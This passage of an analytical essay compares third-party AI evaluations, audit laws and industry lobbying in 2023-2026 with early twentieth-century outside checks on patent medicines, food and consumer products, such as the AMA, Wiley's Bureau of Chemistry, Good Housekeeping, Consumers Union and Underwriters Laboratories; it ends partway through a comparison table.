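AI has no such series of notices. Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to reconstruct one from public documents in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. The study covers evaluations that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

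The researchers first split the reports into separate findings, since one report might describe both a weak safeguard and a harmless benchmark score. They then kept the adverse findings, which had to rest on evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to a possible hazard of a kind covered by developers' own safety frameworks. The last condition makes it harder for companies to object that the researchers invented the dangers. The researchers then applied preset criteria for significant risk and looked for a response from the company.

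| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 |

Only 25 of the 179 significant findings (14.0 per cent) had a response that counted, and the other 86.0 per cent did not. For a response to count, the company had to publicly describe a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly connect it with the outside finding. A general statement that the company took safety seriously was not enough.

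Governments did little more. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action. By contrast, a chemist at the Bureau of Chemistry who found an illegal label in 1910 could expect the analysis to go to a prosecutor.

The 86 per cent may include dangers that companies fixed, so it should not be read as the share they ignored. A developer might fix a problem without announcing it, perhaps because describing the repair would help attackers get around it, or might announce the repair without crediting the evaluator. Both would count as no response. Governments' tests before release are especially likely to lead to such repairs, since the developer can change the model before the public sees it.

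If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 43 per cent of the significant findings would still have had no adequate response. For that share to fall to 10 per cent, companies would have had to deal with about 136 of the 154 in ways the study could not count. That is possible, but developers advertise their safety work in long system cards, and they would have had to pass up the credit for most of these fixes.

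The definition may also miss some useful responses. When METR found fault with the evidence in one of Anthropic's risk reports, Anthropic planned to revise the report. This was a reasonable response to criticism of a document, but it might not count under the study's definition because it changed neither the model nor its safeguards. Companies had also had less time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026 than to findings from 2023. But a company can announce a new safeguard that does not work, so some of the 25 documented responses may not have fixed the problem.

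The study's most convincing result is that, for 154 significant findings, a customer or legislator searching the public record could not confirm that the company had responded adequately. The study also compared AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concluded that AI needs formal rules for giving evaluators access, answering their findings, fixing the problems and checking the fixes.

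Lawsuits are a poor substitute for such rules because they usually need an injured party. California's suit and a class action against OpenAI both followed the attack on Hugging Face. The best time for an evaluator to find a dangerous weakness is before anyone exploits it, but at that point there may be no victim to bring a suit.

A rule requiring AI developers to answer audit findings could be quite modest. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audit with the one in the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the European law, a company that gets anything less than a clean audit has a month to explain in writing how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects one, it must give its reasons and describe any other steps it has taken. It must later publish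 this response with the audit. The auditor still cannot force the company to change anything. But if AI developers had to respond in the same way, researchers repeating the Belfer study could distinguish a refusal to fix a problem from a fix that was never announced.

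## How the medicine and AI industries lobbied over outside checks

A company that faces an outside check can try to change the rules before anyone enforces them. Patent-medicine makers pressured newspapers and legislators for decades, and AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on American politics since 2025. In both industries, some companies asked for stricter rules while others fought them.

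### The red clause

The Proprietary Association of America, the patent-medicine makers' trade body, listed harmless aims in its by-laws, such as protecting trade marks and promoting harmony among members. In 1904, $6,607 of the $8,516 it spent (78 per cent) went to its legislative committee.

Frank J. Cheney, the Association's president, made a catarrh cure. The Association had once spent as much as $75,000 a year to influence legislatures, and Cheney had found a cheaper method. His advertising contracts included a clause, printed in red, that voided the contract if the state or federal government restricted the sale of patent medicines. He told other members that he had signed such contracts with more than 15,000 newspapers in two years. When Illinois wanted to charge him $300, he reminded about forty papers of the clause, and by his account every one of them printed an article the next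 week.

The Association turned this into a system. Its agent in each state watched for hostile bills and telegraphed the text to headquarters, which sent copies to the members. Each maker then wrote to the newspapers it advertised in. In February 1905 Cheney warned papers in Massachusetts that five bills there would force him to stop advertising. In response, one publisher ran an editorial against the main bill, sent a marked copy to every legislator and threatened to withdraw the paper's support from his own representative.

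Several makers also reserved the right to cancel their advertising contracts if a newspaper printed anything that harmed their products. In March 1905, the Massachusetts House spent an afternoon debating whether medicine labels should list their contents. The Springfield *Republican* was the only newspaper in the state to report the debate, according to Sullivan's *The Patent Medicine Conspiracy Against Freedom of the Press* (1905).

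Mark Sullivan had researched the article for the Ladies' Home Journal, whose publisher found it too long and legalistic and offered it to Collier's. The article reproduced the contracts and quoted the minutes of the Association's meetings, including a member's advice to keep the plan out of the published proceedings. Daniel De Leon, who edited a socialist newspaper, thought the exposé might do as much harm as good, but he accepted in *Freedom of the Press* (De Leon, 1905) that its chain of evidence was unbreakable.

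Cheney replied that the clause was an ordinary business precaution, because without it he might have to pay for advertisements in a state where he could no longer sell. The risk was real, since North Dakota had just passed a labelling law and he had withdrawn from the state to avoid publishing his formula. But that risk does not easily explain why he had told the Association's members that the clause "throws the responsibility on the newspapers".

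The clause could fail, as it did in North Dakota. Cheney said that every paper he used there had signed it, yet the papers did not campaign against the law. One reason may be that few editors would have lost much if he alone had withdrawn his advertising. In Kansas he spent about $8,000 a year on more than 500 papers, or less than $16 each. Papers stood to lose far more when makers acted together. After the Cleveland *Press* ran articles attacking the drug trade, a member of the Association asked fifteen manufacturers to complain. Six cancelled their advertising within 48 hours, which cost the paper more than $18,000, and its owner promised to print no more such articles.

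Sullivan's article ended the secrecy that the scheme depended on. Law and Libecap's comparison of the 1903 and 1906 Senate votes weakly supports this account.

### The League for Medical Freedom

Around 1910, reformers wanted a national health bureau to fight epidemics. The National League for Medical Freedom opposed it, and critics of such measures warned of a "medical trust", or doctors' monopoly. Lyman Abbott wrote in a 1910 editorial that he found it hard to think of any commercial interest that would oppose the bureau except the sellers of quack medicines. Science-Based Medicine, a website whose writers campaign against unproven treatments, quotes the editorial.

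That was an inference from motive and does not show who paid for the League. The League's argument could also appeal to people with nothing to sell. The American Medical Association opposed osteopaths and chiropractors, so their patients had some reason to fear a health bureau that doctors might control. A medicine maker who opposed labels could benefit from that fear without mentioning his own product.

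When the German government proposed new restrictions on unqualified healers, opponents in parliament also warned of a medical trust. The American Medical Association's journal reported in 1912 that Prussia had relaxed its rules against such healers in 1869, at the request of Berlin's own medical society. Their number in the city rose from 28 to more than 1,000 in 24 years, although some may have already been practicing in secret.

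### Five years of changes to the Tugwell bill

In June 1933 Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the 1906 Food and Drugs Act. It became known as the Tugwell bill, after Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture who had pushed for it. The bill would have let the FDA act against false advertisements as well as false labels, and an advertisement could count as false if it misled readers by implication. Patent-medicine makers objected, and so did many newspapers and magazines that depended partly on their advertising. Copeland and his colleagues rewrote the bill repeatedly over the next five years.

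Much of the fight was over which agency would control advertising. Medicine makers wanted the FTC, which usually began by ordering a company to stop, rather than the FDA, which could seize goods and seek criminal penalties. They won in March 1938, when the Wheeler-Lea Act gave the FTC authority over false advertising of drugs. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act three months later and left the FDA in charge of labels, so two agencies policed claims about the same medicine. Congress moved prescription-drug advertising to the FDA in 1962, but the FTC kept authority over advertising for most other medicines.

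The delay partly worked against the industry. The original Tugwell bill did not require makers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but Congress added that requirement after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. The final law was therefore stronger than the original bill on safety, though weaker on advertising.

### Vitamins and supplements

Congress later took back some of the FDA's power. According to Blaskiewicz, a 1976 amendment stopped the agency from limiting the strength of vitamins and minerals or classifying them as drugs. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 went further. Unlike a drug maker, a supplement maker does not have to prove to the FDA that its product works before selling it.

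Science-Based Medicine calls the 1994 law a gift to the industry and blames it for a flood of worthless products. Industry pressure does not fully explain the law, because many customers also wanted to buy vitamins without government interference. But the website makes a good point that sellers can keep lobbying for decades because they profit from weaker rules. Nobody earns much by defending a standard, and public anger over a poisoned medicine fades much sooner.

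### Manufacturers that wanted regulation

Other manufacturers supported outside checks that served the public and could also benefit their own businesses. Straight-whiskey distillers backed the 1906 Act, as did the food manufacturer H. J. Heinz. For Heinz, a federal law could restore buyers' trust in packaged food and put pressure on competitors who relied on chemical preservatives. Drug companies that discovered new chemicals mostly supported the American Medical Association's Council.

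### AI money in the 2026 elections

Most of the AI industry's election money has gone through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give directly to candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that a rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

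Dario Amodei gave Public First's network $1 million. Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. The condition keeps Anthropic's money out of campaigns, but a gift for other work can free up a group's remaining funds for campaigns.

By June 2026, groups that favoured stronger AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million from groups that favoured lighter ones, Fortune (2026) reported. Much of this went on a single Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, one of the RAISE Act's two sponsors, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

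AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats over the election cycle. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a figure of $250 million, which also includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry. White found that in races where money could have made a difference, most of it went to candidates who lost. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the seat.

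These defeats are weak evidence about what voters think of audits. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) connects the results with anger over data centres, and the same election gave Democrats control of Congress. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But a super PAC can also influence legislators it never targets. A legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores might hesitate to sponsor a bill like his, and election results would not show that.

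A super PAC spends millions and must disclose its donors, so opponents can make its funding a campaign issue. Cheney avoided this disadvantage because his clause was secret and added nothing to the cost of his advertising.

### Attempts to override state laws

A federal law can block state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans in Congress were trying again in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules the next month.

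In March 2026 the White House (2026) asked Congress to bar states from regulating how companies develop AI. It also asked Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal body to write AI rules. The proposal would still have let states enforce general laws against fraud. If Congress had agreed, Illinois would probably have lost its audit requirement, and a federal one might not have replaced it.

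The usual argument for preemption is that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. This makes sense for a product sold nationwide, but it supports a single strict standard as well as a single weak one.

A draft bill in the House of Representatives would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But it would also have required audits of the leading developers twice as often as Illinois does. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, was a Democrat. The bill's effect on outside checks would depend on how good the federal audits were and whether they continued after the three years.

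### How New York's bill became weaker

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with wording almost identical to California's SB 53, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported. Bores and the other sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, won back some terms, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. They lost a ban on releasing unsafe models. They also lost a test based on the cost of computing, which would have covered developers that had raised a lot of money from investors but earned little, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

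The amendments also changed when a developer must report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers a company produces by training the model. The original Act required a report of any theft. The amended version generally requires one only if the theft leads to death or injury, the San Francisco Public Press found, so the report no longer serves as an early warning.

New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, also required outside audits, but accounts differ on when that requirement was dropped. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (December 2025) still listed an annual independent audit, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final version had none. California's legislators had also removed third-party audits from SB 53.

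There is good evidence that the industry lobbied for changes. The American Prospect reported that the investor Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, and the trade group Tech:NYC had held fundraisers for Hochul. A group supported by Andreessen and Horowitz's firm spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages against the bill. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that venture capitalists had put a lot of pressure on the negotiations.

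It is harder to show that this pressure caused the rewrite. Bores had also co-hosted a fundraiser for Hochul, which brought in nearly $250,000. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC wanted, citing sources who said the group preferred some of the original wording. Hochul may have wanted to match California for its own sake. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a way to reduce the "patchwork" of state policies. Hochul negotiated the changes in private, and California's officials refused to release legislators' correspondence about SB 53, so the public cannot trace each edit to whoever asked for it.

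The Tarbell Center, some of whose funders worry about AI risk, gave the San Francisco Public Press a grant for this reporting. The grant could have affected the reporting's emphasis, but anyone can compare the texts of the laws.

### The calls that stopped the 90-day order

On 21 May 2026, technology executives were travelling to Washington to watch Trump sign the 90-day version of his order on testing AI models. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, had spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

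Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Sacks feared voluntary testing would become a licensing system in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, pointed out that the draft expressly said it did not authorise mandatory licensing. They argued that cancelling the order would leave government access dependent on private deals with no stable rules. But they accepted that the 90 days were a real burden, because a developer that took part would release its model later than a rival that did not. They also doubted that the government had enough staff, since developers had recently released six models in three months.

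On 2 June, Trump signed the version with a 30-day limit. The calls probably mattered, but one person familiar with the decision told Axios that the main reason for the delay was Trump's own dislike of regulation.

The AI industry was also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the voluntary testing in the earlier draft. According to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), they and Google then welcomed the signed order. Semafor reported that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking regulation by the states, with the White House's approval.

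### Do audits protect the leading developers?

Illinois's audit law, SB 315, divided the companies again. The trade groups NetChoice, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to the audits, while OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. The table lists the main positions on the measures in this section. All five companies also signed the White House accord in September.

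| Company | Supported | Opposed or worked against |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SB 53, after spending $200,000 on lobbying over it; Illinois's audits; the 90-day draft; the 30-day order | No public opposition to these measures |
| OpenAI | Illinois's audits; the 90-day draft; the 30-day order | SB 53, which it later wanted to strengthen; its president also helps fund Leading the Future |
| Google | The 30-day order | No open campaign of its own, but it is a partner of the Chamber of Progress |
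| Meta | No public support for these measures | The 90-day draft, through Zuckerberg; also put $65 million into two super PACs, mostly to back candidates in California who favour the industry |
| xAI | No public support for these measures | The 90-day draft, through Musk |

A company's position can be hard to identify when a trade group speaks for many companies. The AI policy website anintent lists Google, Amazon and Andreessen's firm among the partners of the Chamber of Progress, which sent Illinois legislators a letter urging them to reject the bill, but that does not show that Google asked for it. Brockman's donations are his own, so they do not prove that OpenAI's support for audits was insincere, but they help a network that wants to override state laws like the one in Illinois.

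These fights give plenty of evidence that some developers and investors resist checks. They argue that the checks are not ready. TechNet told Illinois legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, Capitol News Illinois reported. The objection is partly right, because no accepted standard for such audits exists. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, responds that audits do not begin until 2028, that the requirement will encourage people to develop the missing methods, and that the auditor's task is fairly modest.

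Some suspect the opposite, that leading developers support audits to protect themselves from competition. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, says they have reasons to favour rules that smaller rivals find burdensome. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, similarly says that voluntary government testing could confirm Anthropic's reputation for safety and set it apart from competitors.

Illinois's audit requirement applies only to large frontier developers, so a small start-up would not have to pay for an audit, and the simple version of this charge does not fit well. The charge is more plausible about competition among the largest companies. Anthropic and OpenAI already work closely with outside evaluators, so a required audit would probably change less for them than for xAI. The requirement could also hinder a fast-growing company just as it became large enough to compete with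 Anthropic and OpenAI.

Neither company has answered this charge directly in its public statements. OpenAI praised Illinois's legislators for their bipartisan leadership, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions". Anthropic's and OpenAI's support for the 90-day draft is better evidence, because taking part could have delayed their own models while competitors released theirs. It suggests that burdening rivals was not their only aim, though the draft committed them to little, since they could have declined to submit any particular model.

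An outside check may work even if its supporters have selfish motives. Whiskey distillers helped pass the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act for their own reasons, and it still made medicine companies list any morphine on the label.

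## What became of the early testing bodies

Some of the organisations that tested American products in the early twentieth century still do, while others stopped or changed what their approval meant. Those documented well enough to compare are the American Medical Association, the federal Bureau of Chemistry, Good Housekeeping magazine, the consumer groups Consumers' Research and Consumers Union, and Underwriters Laboratories. They differed in who paid for the testing, who could dismiss the testers, whether they needed the seller's consent, whether they published failures, and whether anyone acted on their findings.

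### The American Medical Association and its advertisers

The American Medical Association paid for its drug testing out of its publishing income, and drug makers supplied more and more of that income. In 1899 its journal earned $34,000 from advertising, according to *Rockefeller, the Flexner Report, and the American Medical Association*. By 1963 the Association was earning $10.1 million from advertisements in twelve scientific journals and a monthly magazine for the public. Ruge, in *Regulation of Prescription Drug Advertising*, calls the Association the world's largest publisher of prescription-drug advertisements.

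Its leaders knew about the danger. George Simmons, who edited the journal until 1924, compared working with drug advertisers to Faust's deal with the devil. His *Letter from Chicago* (1905) promised that the new Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry would judge drugs whether or not their makers wanted to advertise. Opponents were already alleging favouritism. *After All, What?!* (1910), a hostile editorial, claimed that manufacturers had learned to "stand in" with the Association to protect their business. It named three advertised drugs of undisclosed composition but cited no case in which the Council had changed a verdict to please an advertiser.

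Under Simmons's successor, Morris Fishbein, drug advertising paid a growing share of the Association's running costs, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*. Accepted products could carry a Seal of Acceptance. The Association's Committee on Foods required makers of infant formula to advertise only to doctors. This rule had a medical justification, since a mother might need advice before choosing a formula, but it also made formula one of the journal's most advertised products.

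The political scientist Peter Swenson dates the Association's turn away from reform to about 1920 and blames a few ideologically driven physicians, including Fishbein. Schuster (2023), in *Shifting the Narrative of American Medical History*, warns that historians may find this account too sweeping. The Council's verdicts support the warning, because they did not soften as quickly as advertising income grew. Around 1950, after a quarter of a century of growth in that income, drug companies were selling antihistamines as cures for the common cold, and the Council announced that it "is not convinced" by the evidence. The drugs were among the best-selling medicines in the country. TIME's *Medicine* column reported that the Council also warned of people falling asleep while driving.

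The journal was much less strict about cigarettes, which were not medicines and did not need the Council's approval. For more than 25 years it ran cigarette advertisements, some of which claimed reduced health risks or encouraged doctors to recommend a brand to patients. Alongside these advertisements, it published evidence against smoking, including major reviews on smoking and lung cancer from 1941. Fishbein became a paid consultant to the cigarette maker Lorillard after the Association forced him out in 1949.

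The Association stopped taking tobacco advertisements after 1953. TIME's *Medicine* column put the cost at about $115,000 a year, and said the main reason was that members disliked taking money from companies that filled the popular press with medical claims, with the risk of lung cancer second. In 1962, when Senator Maurine Neuberger urged the Association to take a strong stand against smoking, its leaders announced a committee to study the subject. The Association then dropped the study, reportedly because it could not find enough qualified people, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *AMA Takes No Stand Against Smoking*.

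The largest change to the drug verdicts came in 1955, when, according to Wikipedia's *American Medical Association*, the Association ended its voluntary approval scheme. Makers no longer had to show the Council that a drug worked before advertising it in the journal. Ruge explains that the FTC had no power over advertisements aimed only at doctors if they listed the ingredients and contained no false statement of material fact. So until 1962, neither the Association nor the government required proof that a new drug worked before its maker promoted it to doctors. The Association may have ended the scheme to increase its advertising income. It may also have thought the scheme less necessary because the FDA had been reviewing the safety of new drugs since 1938.

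The best evidence of a softened verdict comes from 1972. A later committee, the Council on Drugs, had called some very profitable drugs "irrational" or "not recommended" in a draft of its reference book, *AMA Drug Evaluations*. The Council's former chairman said that the Association disliked these phrases, wanted drug companies to evaluate the book, and dissolved the Council when the members refused. Science for the People's *M.D.s in the Drug Industry's Pocket* (1976) quotes this account and adds that the Association published the book without those verdicts. Drug advertising made up 26 per cent of the Association's income in 1973.

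If the chairman was right, this was capture, because the Association removed adverse findings after asking for the opinion of the companies concerned, to which it had a large financial tie. But the chairman had just lost a dispute with the Association, and the students who wrote the article were campaigning against the drug industry. They also called the second edition of the book the last, although the book, the American Medical Association's *AMA drug evaluations* (1971), reached a fifth edition in 1983. A guide to the Council's papers, the National Library of Medicine's *Joint meeting of the Council on Drugs and the National Research Council*, confirms that the Council was dissolved in 1972 but does not confirm the reason. A historian could test the main allegation by comparing the draft with the printed book. The Association did gain more control over the book, because by 1983 its own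 employees were writing it, according to *From PPI to PIL to PMI* (1983).

The Bureau of Investigation, Arthur Cramp's old department, pursued quacks, so it had less reason to please drug advertisers. It could also test the quacks without their knowledge. Albert Abrams, a physician, claimed to diagnose disease from a drop of blood with a machine that detected "waves", so the Association sent in rooster blood. Braunold (2021) reports in *How Pseudoscience Generated US Material and Device Regulations* that the diagnosis was a sinus infection and tooth decay. The Association's investigations also encouraged the FDA to take Wilhelm Reich to court, which in 1954 stopped the sale of his "orgone" machines, which supposedly collected a life force.

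The Association closed the department in 1975. Blaskiewicz gives no reason for the closure, so blaming drug money would be a guess. In 1987 a federal judge ruled that the Association had broken antitrust law by organising a boycott of chiropractors, who competed with its members. The judge did not decide whether chiropractic worked, but the ruling supports the old complaint that the Association used its authority against competitors.

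### Wiley is overruled, but his bureau survives

Congress funded Harvey Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry. Its chemists could collect samples without a maker's consent, and prosecutors had to act on their findings. The bureau's weak point was that Wiley worked for the Secretary of Agriculture, who also had to deal with farmers and food companies.

The dispute that damaged Wiley was about food preservatives. From 1902 he fed measured doses of them to young volunteers, whom the newspapers called the Poison Squad, and recorded changes in their weight and health. He concluded that sodium benzoate, which many manufacturers put in ketchup, was harmful. But the volunteers knew they were eating preservatives, and Wiley had no separate untreated group to compare them with.

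Manufacturers appealed to President Theodore Roosevelt, who heard both sides at the White House. By Wiley's account, Roosevelt at first seemed inclined to agree with him about benzoate, but turned against him when Wiley said that the sweetener saccharin was harmful too. Roosevelt used saccharin himself. In 1908 the administration set up a board of five scientists, led by Johns Hopkins University president Ira Remsen, to review disputed questions. Remsen was an awkward choice because his laboratory had discovered saccharin, although a colleague had patented it without him. The Remsen Board ran its own feeding experiments and reported in 1909 that small doses of benzoate were harmless. The government then allowed the preservative as long as the label declared it.

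Wiley believed that the food industry had sought a second opinion because it disliked the first. He was probably right, but the second opinion seems to have been better, since the FDA still allows up to 0.1 per cent benzoate in food. A company can have a selfish reason for challenging a verifier's mistake, but a verifier that nobody can overrule may keep repeating its mistakes. The procedure still gave manufacturers an advantage, because the board reviewed the questions the Secretary sent it, and manufacturers had more opportunity than consumers to get a question sent.

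In 1911 Wiley's opponents in the department accused him of arranging to pay an outside expert, Henry Rusby, more than the law allowed. President Taft cleared Wiley, but the quarrels continued and Wiley resigned in March 1912.

The Bureau carried on under a new chief, Carl Alsberg, because the 1906 Act had given the job of examining food and drugs to the Bureau, not to Wiley personally. Politicians could therefore make the chief chemist's job unbearable, but they would have needed to change the law to end the testing. In 1927 Congress separated the enforcement work from the chemical research and moved enforcement to a new agency, which took the name Food and Drug Administration in 1930.

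### Good Housekeeping's seal

Wiley went straight from the government to Good Housekeeping, where he ran a laboratory and wrote about food and health until shortly before his death in 1930. The magazine had been testing household goods since 1900 and had introduced a seal of approval in 1909. William Randolph Hearst's publishing company bought the magazine in 1911.

The magazine vouched for the goods it advertised and turned away advertisements for products its staff rejected. This gave readers some protection, especially while other magazines accepted nearly any advertisement. But the laboratory depended on a publisher that relied on advertising income, and every rejection cost that publisher money. The magazine did not normally name the products that failed, so a reader who saw no seal on a product could not tell whether it had failed a test, never been tested or come from a company that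 did not advertise there.

The FTC had acted against a deceptive drug advertisement as early as 1918. The Supreme Court's 1931 Raladam ruling badly hampered this work, as Kintner (1961), then the FTC's chairman, recalled in a speech. The ruling required the agency to show that a deception had hurt competitors. The Wheeler-Lea Act of 1938 removed that requirement. In August 1939 the FTC issued a complaint against Good Housekeeping, alleging that the magazine's seals and guarantees misled the public and that its advertising pages contained false and exaggerated claims. Some seals marked products as tested and approved by the magazine, but the FTC alleged that the testing was often inadequate for the claims in the advertisements.

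Richard Berlin, a senior Hearst executive, blamed the complaint on Communists in the consumer movement. In 1941 the FTC ordered Good Housekeeping to stop making the misleading claims. The magazine dropped the words "tested and approved" and adopted a seal that promised a replacement or refund if a product was defective or not as advertised.

This was a different and more honest promise, and it cost the magazine money if a product failed. A buyer whose toaster breaks can ask for a refund, but one who takes a worthless tonic and recovers naturally has no reason to. The new seal therefore worked best for faults that buyers could find themselves, and added least for the goods on which they most needed an outside check.

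### Consumers' Research and Consumers Union

Consumers' Research, which sold its reports to subscribers, tried to avoid the problem by taking no advertising. It grew out of *Your Money's Worth*, a 1927 book by Stuart Chase and Frederick Schlink, which argued that shoppers needed the kind of test results that government buyers already had. A few years later, Fishbein claimed in an article that much of the organization's work was based on the American Medical Association's.

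The group's independence from manufacturers did not help its staff when they disagreed with its management. Schlink and a small circle of allies controlled the organisation. In 1935 some employees formed a union, management dismissed three of them, and about forty went on strike. Schlink's side called the strike a Communist plot. In 1936 the strikers and their supporters founded a rival, Consumers Union, with Arthur Kallet as director. Its subscribers could vote for the board, which made it harder for one founder to keep control.

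Consumers Union bought products anonymously in ordinary shops, as the Association's chemists had done in 1905, so makers could not refuse to take part. It published the names of products it rated "not acceptable" and forbade companies to use good ratings in their advertisements.

Newspapers and magazines that depended on advertising had little reason to welcome Consumers Union, and dozens refused to print its advertisements for subscribers. Its political enemies were more dangerous. J. B. Matthews, who had helped run Consumers' Research during the strike, became an investigator for the congressional committee on "un-American activities". In December 1939, four months after the FTC's complaint against Good Housekeeping, he issued a report that accused Consumers Union and other consumer groups of serving the Communist Party. Some of the founders did have ties to the radical left, but those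 ties had no bearing on whether its product rankings were correct. The committee did not clear the organisation until 1954.

Manufacturers later took the group to court. The loudspeaker maker Bose sued over a 1970 review and lost in the Supreme Court in 1984. Suzuki sued over a 1988 report that its Samurai, a small off-road car, rolled over too easily. The case ended in 2004 without a payment or a retraction. The federal road safety agency had declined to order a recall, so the group's power in that dispute came almost entirely from the large number of people who stopped buying the Samurai.

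Consumer Reports made mistakes despite its independence. In January 2007 it reported that most of the infant car seats it had tested failed in crashes. The outside laboratory had run the side-impact tests at a much higher speed than intended, and the magazine withdrew the report within two weeks, after the federal highway safety agency questioned it. Although seat makers could not have stopped publication, a government laboratory was able to repeat the test.

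Consumers Union now uses the name of its magazine, Consumer Reports, and has millions of subscribers. It still buys the products it tests, although it also earns commissions when readers follow links from its website to shops. Consumers' Research stopped testing products in the early 1980s. Both groups had refused advertising from the start, so independence from advertisers was not enough to keep a verifier going. Consumers Union also had far more readers and could replace its leaders.

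### Why insurers wanted honest tests

Underwriters Laboratories shows that a commercial interest can sometimes make a verifier more honest. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, went to Chicago in 1893 to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair. The next year he opened a small laboratory with money from fire insurers, who were losing a lot of money on fires caused by faulty electrical equipment.

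An insurer loses money if a laboratory passes a dangerous product. Suppose insurers cover 50,000 buildings with a certain type of switch, and a hidden fault gives each building an extra one-in-2,000 chance of a fire every year. That makes 25 extra fires a year. At $3,000 a fire, the insurers lose $75,000 a year, far more than a test costs. They also lose money if the laboratory fails good products, because builders then have fewer safe switches to choose from and more reason to ignore the label. A manufacturer, however, loses only if the laboratory fails a good product, and may gain if it passes a dangerous one.

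Insurers' interests only partly match the public's. A fire insurer has little financial reason to look for shock hazards that could injure a child but not damage the house. It can also raise premiums instead of preventing losses. Any single insurer might prefer to let its competitors pay for the tests, which is one reason the insurers funded the laboratory together.

Manufacturers soon began paying fees for tests, and within a few decades the laboratory no longer needed the insurers' money. The companies it checked were now paying for its work, but several things limited the damage. Insurers and local electrical inspectors still relied on the label, and many building codes required approved equipment, so a manufacturer could not easily sell a product that had failed. The laboratory also sent inspectors to factories unannounced to see whether later products matched the sample it had tested.

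But it usually tested only what manufacturers submitted, and it listed approved products publicly while keeping failures confidential. Manufacturers could also cheat. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric disclosed that the company had used deceptive practices to get its circuit breakers approved. Millions of American homes had them, and a circuit breaker that doesn't trip can let a wire overheat and start a fire.

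The laboratory was a non-profit for most of its history. In 2012 it moved its testing and certification business into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions, which went public in April 2024. A non-profit parent kept control, and separate non-profit bodies do safety research and write standards. Shareholders now gain directly when the company wins more testing work, and manufacturers can take that work to competing laboratories. This increases the pressure on the company to please manufacturers, but the change of ownership does not show that its tests have become less strict. Finding out would require comparing failure rates, or fires in approved products, before and after 2012.

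### The five bodies compared

| Body | Who paid | Who could dismiss the testers | Tests without consent? | Failures published? | Who acted on them | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association | Its journals, increasingly through drug advertising | Its own leaders | Yes | Yes | Doctors and its journal, and officials in fraud cases | Drug approval ended in 1955; Bureau of Investigation closed in 1975 |
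| Bureau of Chemistry | Congress | The Secretary of Agriculture and the president | Yes | Yes, after court judgments | Prosecutors and courts | Its enforcement work passed to the FDA |
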